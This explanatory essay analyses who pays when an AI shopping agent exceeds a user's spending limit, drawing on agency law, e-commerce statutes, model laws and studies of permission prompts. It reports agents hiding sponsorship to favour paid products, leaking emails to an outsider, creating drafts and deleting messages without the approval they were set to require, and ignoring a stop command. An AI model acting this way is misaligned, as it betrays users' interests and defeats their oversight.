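A user can approve an agent's unauthorized purchase without saying so. *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction, counts conduct as approval if it makes sense only if the person meant to approve. Wearing a coat the agent bought all winter after seeing the receipt would be an example. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant facts.

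With AI agents, the question of what the user knew could come up more often. The agent that bought the coat may also read the buyer's email, file the receipt and report only that a coat is on its way. If she wears the coat without having seen the price, she hasn't knowingly approved paying $260. But she can't ignore obvious warnings. According to the American Law Institute, the Ninth Circuit found that one company had not ratified unlawful acts because it didn't know about them and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A $260 alert from her bank might well be such information.

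She generally can't keep the coat and pay only $200. DeMott explains that most legal systems don't let a principal ratify only the parts of a deal she likes, because the third party would end up with a contract it never agreed to. Dutch law is an exception and may sometimes require the third party to accept a partial ratification.

The buyer can also lose her claim against the agent for the extra $60 if she keeps the coat. In the United States, ratification normally releases the agent, but not if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. So if the shop refuses returns and the buyer keeps the coat to avoid losing $260, she should still have a claim. French and Belgian law let her ratify while expressly reserving her rights against the agent.

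Accepting compensation from someone else doesn't necessarily ratify an unauthorized deal. DeMott discusses a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the insurer argued that by doing so he had approved the settlement. The court didn't accept that this was clearly ratification, because nothing the client signed for the fund indicated it. By the same reasoning, a buyer who accepts a $60 credit from her agent provider has probably not approved the purchase unless the paperwork says so.

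The power to ratify also gives the buyer, over the shop, an advantage that DeMott compares to an option. She could wait a week to see whether the coat goes on sale elsewhere before she decides. American law lets the shop withdraw before she ratifies, but English law doesn't. German law lets the shop demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

### What a human agent would owe her

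The rules so far mostly concern the shop. A human agent would also owe duties to the buyer, which matter most when the shop can hold the buyer to the purchase.

| Duty | Test | How the coat agent could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job | It picks the $260 coat over the same coat at $190 because its provider earns a commission |
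| Obedience | The agent must stay within its actual authority and follow lawful instructions | It spends $260 without asking |
| Care | The agent must show the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances | It overlooks a delivery charge on the checkout page |

Obedience is the simplest of these to apply. An agent who oversteps by honest mistake has still breached it, according to DeMott.

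How much care an agent's duty of care requires depends on what the agent is compared with. If the standard is a competent human shopper, current software will often fall short. If it is other AI agents, the standard could be very low, given how often they failed in Visa's shopping test. Kolt adds that the law holds agents with special skills to a higher standard, so a specialist shopping agent would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt worries that this could discourage well-funded companies from building specialist agents.

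Loyalty is the hardest duty for a user to check. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $425 and $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The price is within her budget, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer.

This worry is plausible. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models, some of them old. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some promoted payday loans when the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) required it.

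A principal can agree to a conflict of interest, but the Restatement requires the agent to deal fairly and disclose the material facts. The consent must also cover a specific act or a type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. A clear notice that the provider earns commission from clothing shops might be enough, but a sentence about "commercial partners" on page 30 of the terms probably wouldn't be.

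### Is the software an agent in law?

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. The coat buyer would have trouble arguing both, because she can rely on the limit only if the law treats her software, or someone behind it, as an agent with limited authority. If the software isn't an agent, the order starts to look like her own act.

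The orthodox position is that software isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement allows only persons to be agents, which includes companies and governments but requires the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook that a computer program can't be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. Kolt notes that the Restatement supports its position with a single article from 2000 and doesn't mention earlier scholarship on the other side. That makes the Restatement a weaker authority on this point than its reputation suggests, but software still lacks the legal capacity it requires.

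**The software is a tool.** On this view, the buyer placed the $260 order, just as someone who misdials has still made the call. The view is simple, and it stops people from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe how Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

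But the coat buyer has less control than Air Canada, which put the chatbot on its own website and could correct it. She can't inspect or retrain her agent. Treating the agent as a tool also leaves no obvious role for the $200 limit, even if the shop saw it. Her lawyer would have to turn to the law on mistakes in contracts or to the electronic contracting statutes. The scholars Kolt quotes disagree about whether agency law would do better. Scherer thinks it already allows for agents who disobey, while Bayern thinks it needlessly complicates cases where algorithms act unexpectedly.

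**The agent provider is the legal agent.** A company can be a legal agent even if its software can't. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer could claim in court that the provider was acting for her, and that the court would look at how she set up the AI agent and at the terms she accepted. If the court agreed with her, the provider would owe her loyalty, obedience and care, and she could sue it for the $60.

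This would give users the most protection, and *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' argument, calls it the only plausible option. In the later version, they are more pessimistic. They argue that no single company fits the role, since one trains the model, another may host it and a third builds the product. The argument is persuasive for a company that only trained the model, but less so for the one that sells the service, takes the buyer's instructions and sends the order. A law firm also depends on suppliers its clients never meet, and it is still the clients' agent.

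The user's contract with the provider is a bigger obstacle. Stern and Greenwood report that some providers' terms state an agency relationship, but suggest that others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. That label may not free them of duties to the user, since a real-estate broker is often an independent contractor and still owes duties to the client. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can also use arbitration clauses, bans on class actions and caps on liability to limit what users recover. Someone who runs open-source software on her own computer may have no provider to sue.

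Another limit appears in the same paper's airline example, where a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight under $300 is at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative. Users may not notice the difference between the airline's agent and their own, because both chat politely and take instructions.

**Agency law is only an analogy.** Kolt uses it to identify problems with AI agents, such as vague authority and divided loyalty, and expressly doesn't examine whether it applies to them as law. Kolt's analysis identifies these problems well, but Desai and Riedl object that it focuses on harm to the principal and neglects the third parties whom agency law also protects. Their objection is largely fair, since Kolt's discussion of authority is mainly about how an agent should read its instructions, while the coat buyer's problem is that the shop never saw them.

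Desai and Riedl also use agency law only by analogy, but they treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They would control what agents can do through APIs (the interfaces programs use to communicate with one another) and would train models to be loyal as well as helpful. A blocked payment is better for the user than a lawsuit, but an agent can bypass a shop's agent interface by using the shop's ordinary web pages. And if the controls fail, a judge can't determine from an analogy who owes the $60.

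### Does the analogy mislead users?

In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues warn of "misplaced reliance", in which people hear the word "agent" and assume the software is legally bound to be loyal to them. They argue that it can't be, because its behaviour reflects the wishes of several companies as well as the user's, and outsiders can sometimes redirect it. They cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

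Such failures are a good reason not to trust the software as one would trust a solicitor, but a weaker reason not to impose the duty on a company. Human agents also take bribes and leak secrets, and the law holds them liable when they do. The practical danger is that users will rely on a duty that nobody has accepted. It is unclear how many do, since few adults in the survey Wahba reported trusted AI to handle transactions.

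### Which rules work without a mind

Apparent authority applies fairly easily to AI agents, because it depends on the buyer's conduct and the shop's belief. The Restatement defines it as a power of "an agent or other actor", which might let a court include software, although the definition clearly wasn't written with software in mind. A limit that the shop can see also works for AI agents, because it makes the shop's belief unreasonable whether or not the agent has beliefs of its own. Estoppel also depends on what the two people or companies knew and did.

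Ratification likewise needs only the buyer's knowledge and approval, but it may be hard to apply to software. In the Ninth Circuit decision, four other companies could not ratify a business's acts because it was not their agent and had not claimed to be. If software can't be an agent, a shop might have to show that the software's provider acted as the buyer's agent. A court could instead hold that a buyer who knowingly keeps a $260 coat has accepted the shop's offer.

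The test for actual authority refers to what the agent reasonably believes, so it needs some adjustment for AI agents. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the buyer's instructions. That works well for an instruction like "up to $200", but less well when the agent has inferred her wishes from two years of past purchases, because, as FBT Gibbons points out, it's hard to trace such an inference back to anything she communicated. A court could use the same test to decide whether the agent obeyed her.

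The agent's own consent has no such substitute. An agency relationship requires the agent to agree to act under the principal's control, and software hasn't agreed to anything when someone starts it. Personal liability doesn't carry over to AI agents either. The human assistant in Riedl and Desai's example knows they will owe the extra $50, so they have a good reason to check the price before paying. An AI agent has no money or anything else to lose, so any threat of liability has to fall on a person or company that can change how the agent behaves.

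## What do e-commerce laws say about contracts made by software?

Companies used software to reorder stock long before AI agents existed, and American law has had rules for contracts made this way for about 25 years. The drafters treated the software as a tool rather than a legal agent, and mostly left the courts to decide what its user owes when it does something she didn't want.

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* (UETA), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA aims only to prevent people from escaping a contract merely because it is electronic. It doesn't change the rest of contract law, which covers most of the coat buyer's difficulties.

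### An order that no person reviewed

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program used "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without a person reviewing what it does. The official comment adds that whoever uses one is generally responsible for the results.

The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they also foresaw software that could learn from experience and write new instructions for itself. They expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened. The coat buyer's agent therefore fits the definition fairly well.

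Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. States have enacted this largely as drafted, and Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* uses the same words. So the buyer can't escape the $260 order just because she had never heard of the coat. According to the comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". That explanation suits a stock system that orders what its owner told it to order, but it fits the coat purchase poorly, because the buyer's only instruction to her agent about price was to spend no more than $200.

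Section 9 covers attribution, which means treating a machine's act as the act of a particular person. An order is attributable to the buyer if it was her act, and under the comment, the acts of her electronic agent count as hers. The comment's example is a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within particular parameters.

Unlike the computer in that example, the coat agent went outside its parameters. The buyer's lawyer could argue that an order outside the limit wasn't her act, just as an employee's unauthorised order might not be the employer's. The argument is reasonable but will probably fail. The drafters wanted courts to attribute a record to a person and never to the machine, and the only candidate here besides the buyer is the agent provider, which wasn't trying to buy a coat.

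Even if the order is attributed to her, she may not have to pay. The statement in the drafters' introduction that machines "will bind the user of the machine" goes further than the Act itself. Under section 9(b), the effect of an order attributed to her depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law. A court could release her, for example, because the shop had seen the $200 limit and so couldn't rely on apparent authority.

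A login or a signed mandate can help prove attribution, because UETA lets a party use evidence that a security procedure worked. That evidence would make it hard for the buyer to blame a hacker.

Congress enacted a matching rule in 2000 in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN. Under section 101(h), a contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable to someone, so that depends on state law. E-SIGN also has no rule about errors, and a buyer in New York can't use UETA's rule because the state hasn't adopted UETA.

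### Does the error rule help the coat buyer?

Suppose a person ordering from a website types 1,000 instead of 100, and the goods ship before she notices. Section 10(2) of UETA lets her undo the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. When she learns of it, she must promptly tell the seller that she didn't intend the order and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods. She also must not have used the goods or benefited from them.

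Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads this rule as a significant protection for people who use shopping agents, because they may cancel an agent's purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The coat buyer could then return the coat and owe nothing.

The text doesn't cover the coat buyer's case, because it applies to a mistake that a person makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". She made no error, and the agent that did was her own. The comment explicitly limits this part of the rule to human errors. It classes a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error" and leaves it mainly to the general law of mistake.

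Small changes to the facts help her more, or at least give her something to argue:

- **She mistypes her own limit.** She tells her agent "$2,000" instead of "$200", and it buys a coat for $1,900. The error is now human, and she could argue that the agent is really the provider's machine. But the rule seems to assume that the machine belongs to whoever received the order, because that is the person she must notify and repay. The shop had no part in her typing error.
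- **She uses the shop's own assistant.** She asks it for two coats when she wants one, and it places the order immediately. This is the case the rule was written for, with a chatbot in place of a web form. She loses the protection if the assistant showed her the order and asked her to confirm it.

Confirmation screens would be a problem if a legislature simply extended the rule to agents' errors. The drafters recommended these screens because a person would read them. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the mistake by clicking "confirm", and the shop would have offered a chance to correct it even though no human saw the screen.

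Section 10(1), a neglected part of the same section, may be more useful. It applies when two parties have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one of them follows it. The party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by doing the same. This rule covers mistakes by machines as well as people. Checking each order against a signed mandate looks like such a procedure. If the shop had agreed to make that check and skipped it, the buyer would have a decent argument for cancelling.

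She would still face two obstacles. Section 10 covers errors in a "transmission between parties", but the shop received exactly the order that her agent sent. Also, in Google's AP2 protocol, the company that supplies the payment credential normally checks the $200 ceiling, which the shop may never see, so an agreement with that company may not count as an agreement with the shop.

The remaining possibility is the law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of general contract law, a party who alone made a mistake can sometimes cancel the contract. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the deal and materially affect it, and the party must not bear the risk of the mistake. Also, either enforcing the contract would have to be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Paying an extra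 $60 for a coat worth $260 is unlikely to meet this test. If the agent had ordered forty coats, the shop would have had some reason to suspect a mistake.

UETA does not let the parties contract out of section 10(2) or the reference to the law of mistake. But the law of mistake lets the parties agree on who bears a risk, so a shop could say in its terms that customers bear the risk of their own agents' errors. A court would then have to decide whether that clause was fair and whether the customer had accepted it.

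### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other?

Under the law of mistake, the outcome often depends on what the other party knew. If that party's software accepted the order without anyone reviewing it, it isn't obvious whose knowledge a court should examine.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that one of its directors had largely written. The program needed market data to set its prices, so the director had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the data ran short.

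In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, which stopped the flow of market data. Its platform wrongly classified some customers as having too little collateral for their loans and automatically began to close their positions. The only orders left were at extreme prices, so those customers bought ether from B2C2 at its fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

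Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. The court rejected this by four to one. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data was scarce, and the court didn't find that he had meant to exploit other traders' mistakes. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, which isn't a mistake about the terms of a trade. Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

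Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing those trades. In his view, any such trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong with a computer.

The dissent seems the better guide for AI agents. The majority's test depends on a programmer who can foresee roughly what the program will do, but neither the user nor any of the companies behind a shopping agent had this particular coat in mind. The trial judge expected the law to develop differently for AI that might have "a mind of its own".

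The choice between the two approaches would also matter if the shop had received the coat buyer's $200 limit in a data field that its checkout software ignored. Under the majority's approach, she would need to show what the people who set up the checkout knew, perhaps that they had seen such fields and decided to ignore them. Under Lord Mance's, she could ask what a shopkeeper would have realised on reading the order. Neither approach binds American courts or helps her if the limit never reached the shop.

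### When the shop's software is wrong

A customer has a stronger position when the company's own software makes the mistake. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), where the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy tickets at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this advice by ruling out refunds after travel.

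Moffatt kept a screenshot, but Air Canada refused to pay. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

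The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on bad information, but it did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. If a shop's chatbot told the coat buyer's agent that delivery was free and the shop then charged her $60 for it, she could make a similar claim. She would have to show that relying on the answer was reasonable even though only her software had read it.

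### Two model laws, one coat

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is binding only in countries that enact it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) acknowledges that earlier e-commerce texts assumed a business ran its own system or had someone run it on its behalf, but that parties may now use systems that other companies designed and operate, and over which they have little control.

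The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, adopted its own model rules on 15 April 2025. They are specifically for consumers and the "digital assistants" that make contracts for them. The 25 articles also cover the companies that supply the assistants, according to the institute's announcement, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main rules on contracts.

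| Issue | UNCITRAL model law | European Law Institute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act is it? | The act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure (article 7) | Normally the consumer's |
| What if the result was unexpected? | The other party can't rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it (article 8, optional) | The rules limit attribution if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations (article 22) |
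| Can the user object before the contract exists? | The model law has no rule on this | The supplier must build in a confirmation or objection step, or let consumers opt out entirely (article 6) |
| Is the supplier liable? | Other law decides | The rules cover the supplier's contract with the consumer and its liability to third parties |

Under article 7 of the UNCITRAL text, the coat order is the buyer's act. A court would identify the user by looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The agent provider has a good deal of control, but the buyer chose the task and would get the coat. She can't avoid attribution merely by showing that the result surprised her.

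Article 8 could still stop the shop from relying on the order, but the buyer would have to show that she couldn't reasonably have expected her agent to spend $260. She had told it not to, but the shop could argue that shopping agents make so many mistakes that this one was predictable. She would then have to argue, awkwardly, that she had good reason to trust the software.

Even if she succeeded on that point, she would still have to show that the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect the purchase. She would have a good case if the order displayed her limit, but would lose if the limit was private. That is close to the result under agency law, which UNCITRAL says article 7 isn't meant to displace. Article 8 applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, so a shop could try to exclude it in its terms. She could use consumer-protection law in either case.

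UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine what someone knew when software acted for them. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person put it to use. The drafters left this to judges, so courts in a country that adopts article 8 will still have to choose between tests like the majority's and Lord Mance's in *Quoine*.

The European Law Institute's rules would let the buyer stop the purchase before it happens. With a confirmation step, the agent would show her the $260 coat and wait for her approval. With an objection step, it might tell her that it will buy the coat in an hour unless she stops it. An objection step is less useful to someone who is asleep or driving. It may also weaken her case afterwards, since a court could find it hard to call the purchase unexpected if she had an hour's warning.

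If the agent buys the coat without giving her that chance, article 22 seems to protect her more than UNCITRAL's article 8 does. The institute's summary bases the exception on reasonable expectations about the assistant and does not mention what the shop knew. A buyer with a $200 limit might therefore escape the contract even if the shop had no way to discover the limit. It is less clear how far over the limit the agent must go. An order for $205 breaches her instruction, but a court might well think that anyone who uses a shopping agent should expect such small errors.

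Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, said at the webinar that this may be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The shop in the coat case, for example, has done nothing wrong. Tang also suggested that the rules look more like agency law than the institute's description of assistants as "tools" implies. That seems right, since tools aren't usually subject to expectations that they can exceed.

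Supplier liability partly answers the concern about traders. If the buyer isn't bound, the shop might recover its loss from the agent provider, which is much better placed than either of them to fix the software. If the buyer is bound, she would rely on her own contract with the provider. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, from an earlier stage of the same project, expected to resolve liability this way, under existing EU directives on digital services and consumer sales. An agent that ignores the spending limit its provider advertised would presumably not conform to the contract.

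Those directives give her limited help. Under the directive on digital services, a consumer can ask the supplier to fix the service, reduce its price or end the contract. A price reduction is worth nothing if the agent was free. She would have to recover the $60 as damages, and national law decides whether she can claim them.

Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads the digital transition unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the rules at the same event but warned that some may go too far and hold back innovation. For a coat, the dispute may not matter much in Europe, because the buyer can usually return it within 14 days. It matters more for purchases that the right of withdrawal doesn't cover, such as a hotel room for a particular night.

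### Giving the user's settings legal effect by contract

Legislatures may take years to adopt either text. In the meantime, businesses could put similar rules in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, as part of a joint project with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute (ELI) hasn't adopted the draft of 28 May 2026, which applies only to businesses.

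It offers a choice of three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The first compares the software's action with the limits in the contract between the parties, and the second compares it with what the parties could reasonably have expected. The third covers any action that departs from the limits or goals the user gave the software, provided that the user set them as the contract allows. Under the third definition, a company that set its purchasing agent's limit at $200 would have a simple argument against a $260 order, because it wouldn't need to prove that anyone was surprised.

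The parties then choose what happens if the outcome is unexpected. In one version, the company isn't bound. In another, it stays bound unless it promptly tells the seller that it doesn't want the deal. In a third, it can keep the deal if it promptly says so. The company has less room to wait for a better price under the notice requirement than under ratification.

A marketplace could put such terms in its agreements with all its business users, so that a limit set by one user would have an agreed effect on thousands of sellers without a new statute. The drafters think some of the terms could eventually be adapted for consumers, subject to the law on unfair terms. The sellers would have to accept the terms first, and they have little obvious reason to bear the cost of limits they can't see. They might agree more readily if every order had to display its limit.

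### The Digital Fairness Act and the case for rules on agents

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations. A companion directive would simplify other consumer rules and amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which provides the 14-day right of withdrawal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes new rules on deceptive design, influencer marketing, targeted advertising, personalised pricing and virtual currencies in games. As the blog describes them, none of these rules is specific to AI agents.

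Some could apply to agents anyway. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An agent provider is a trader with an online interface, so if its approval screen steered the coat buyer towards a higher spending limit than she had asked for, she would have a plausible complaint. A breach of Article 10 would count as unfair without further proof.

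The outcome is less clear if a shop's page tricks her agent and she never sees the page herself. The agent isn't a consumer. She could argue that the page distorted her economic behaviour, because the agent was spending her money, but a court would have to accept that a person can be manipulated through software acting on her behalf.

Christoph Busch, one of the four lawyers who led the drafting of the European Law Institute's rules, had asked the Commission to address such cases directly. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarises his proposals. Busch wanted the Digital Fairness Act to cover AI agents expressly and to explain how its usual benchmark, the average consumer, applies when software makes the decision. He also wanted shops to offer standard interfaces through which agents could buy, cancel and withdraw, with signals that carry the consumer's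 confirmation. Agents would have to show what they were doing, record their reasons, let people override them, and resist hijacking.

The confirmation signal would help the coat buyer most, because a shop required to receive one could refuse an order without it. The records would help her prove her limit later. The provisions on deceptive design offer neither of these protections.

The argument for general rules is reasonable. UETA's definition of an electronic agent still works after more than 25 years because its drafters didn't tie it to the software of 1999. But UETA's error rule supports Busch. It assumes that a person is dealing with a machine, so it doesn't protect her when she uses a machine of her own. A fairness law built around what consumers see on a screen could fail in the same way.

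The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions on the proposal and could still add rules on agents. As drafted, the proposal would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

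## How much may an agent do without asking?

The coat buyer would have no dispute with the shop if her agent had stopped at $260 and asked her. Most agents let users choose whether the agent asks before every action, only before risky ones, or hardly ever. But the questions only help if the user reads them, and people who use agents all day mostly just click "allow".

### Four settings

The strictest setting is to ask every time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode called "Manually approve" that users can choose for the company's browser agent. In the newer version of the product, the agent in this mode pauses before each action, and the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.

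Other agents ask only before certain kinds of action. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Customers of OpenAI's workplace agents choose which actions need approval, and can require the agent to ask before it edits a spreadsheet or sends an email, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about OpenAI's new workspace agents*.

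An agent can also ask only when an action exceeds a threshold. The coat buyer's threshold is $200, but these products mostly base theirs on risk, and the provider decides what counts as risky. When ChatGPT asks to act in a connected app, the user may be able to choose "Allow low-risk actions", which covers that request and similar ones later (OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*). In Claude's auto mode, a second AI model reviews each action and blocks the dangerous ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for most subscribers to its coding agent from 14 August, and an update extended it to most Claude apps in late October.

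Finally, an agent can act first and report afterwards. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking and the programmer reviews the changes later. This suits work that is easy to undo, such as editing a file that the programmer can restore. It suits messaging a seller less well, because the coat buyer can't unsend the message.

The names of these settings can mislead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. Claude, when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode opened Gmail in a remote browser where they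 couldn't set any permissions. Both companies have since changed their products.

An instruction typed into the chat gives even less protection than a setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

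### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting a task, which suggests that they can be choosy. But users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

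Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

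The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may do better in real work. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6%, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

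Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose different modes for different work.

Many users eventually stop answering prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study, from February, of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic took the rise as a sign of growing trust, but added that some people may just have been changing a setting they had never liked, since Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time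 (*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*), so some of them now watch the agent work instead of approving each action.

Programmers describe their own habits more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 programmers and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of being faster. But most also have firm limits, at least in principle. In the survey, 62% said they would never let an agent have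 sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it administrator rights on their computer.

Yan's study is the most useful for shopping agents, because it excluded people who work in software. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

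The people who wrote their own rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every time and 54% for those with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later, and then they mostly said yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as excessive because nobody had requested it, but all 31 people in the rules group who saw that prompt allowed it. The simulation also involved no real money or messages, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. The result still gives reason to doubt that users can settle their permissions in advance.

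### What a tired click means

A permission prompt fails if the user has stopped reading, and it can fail even if she reads every word. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for instance, authorises whatever code is in that script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some agents show even less, asking "Allow this action?" with no context, which leaves the user more or less guessing.

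The click probably has legal effect anyway. If the coat buyer presses "allow" on a $260 order, she has told the agent that she wants the coat. Under ordinary agency principles, telling a human assistant the same thing would give the assistant actual authority to buy it. It would hardly matter that she was answering her fortieth prompt of the day. So a prompt she doesn't read can leave her worse off than no prompt, because without it she could still argue that the order broke her limit. Her best argument after clicking would be that the prompt left out something important, such as the total.

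### A prompt budget

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful, and compare asking about all 100 with asking about only the 10 riskiest. The expected number of harmful actions that the user stops is

2 × *r* × *a*,

where *r* is the chance that a harmful action comes up as a prompt, and *a* is the chance that she refuses it when it does.

If the agent asks about everything, *r* is 1. To estimate *a*, we use Anthropic's figures and assume that she refuses 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest. If harmful actions are equally likely at any time of day, *a* averages 11%, and she stops 0.22 harmful actions a day.

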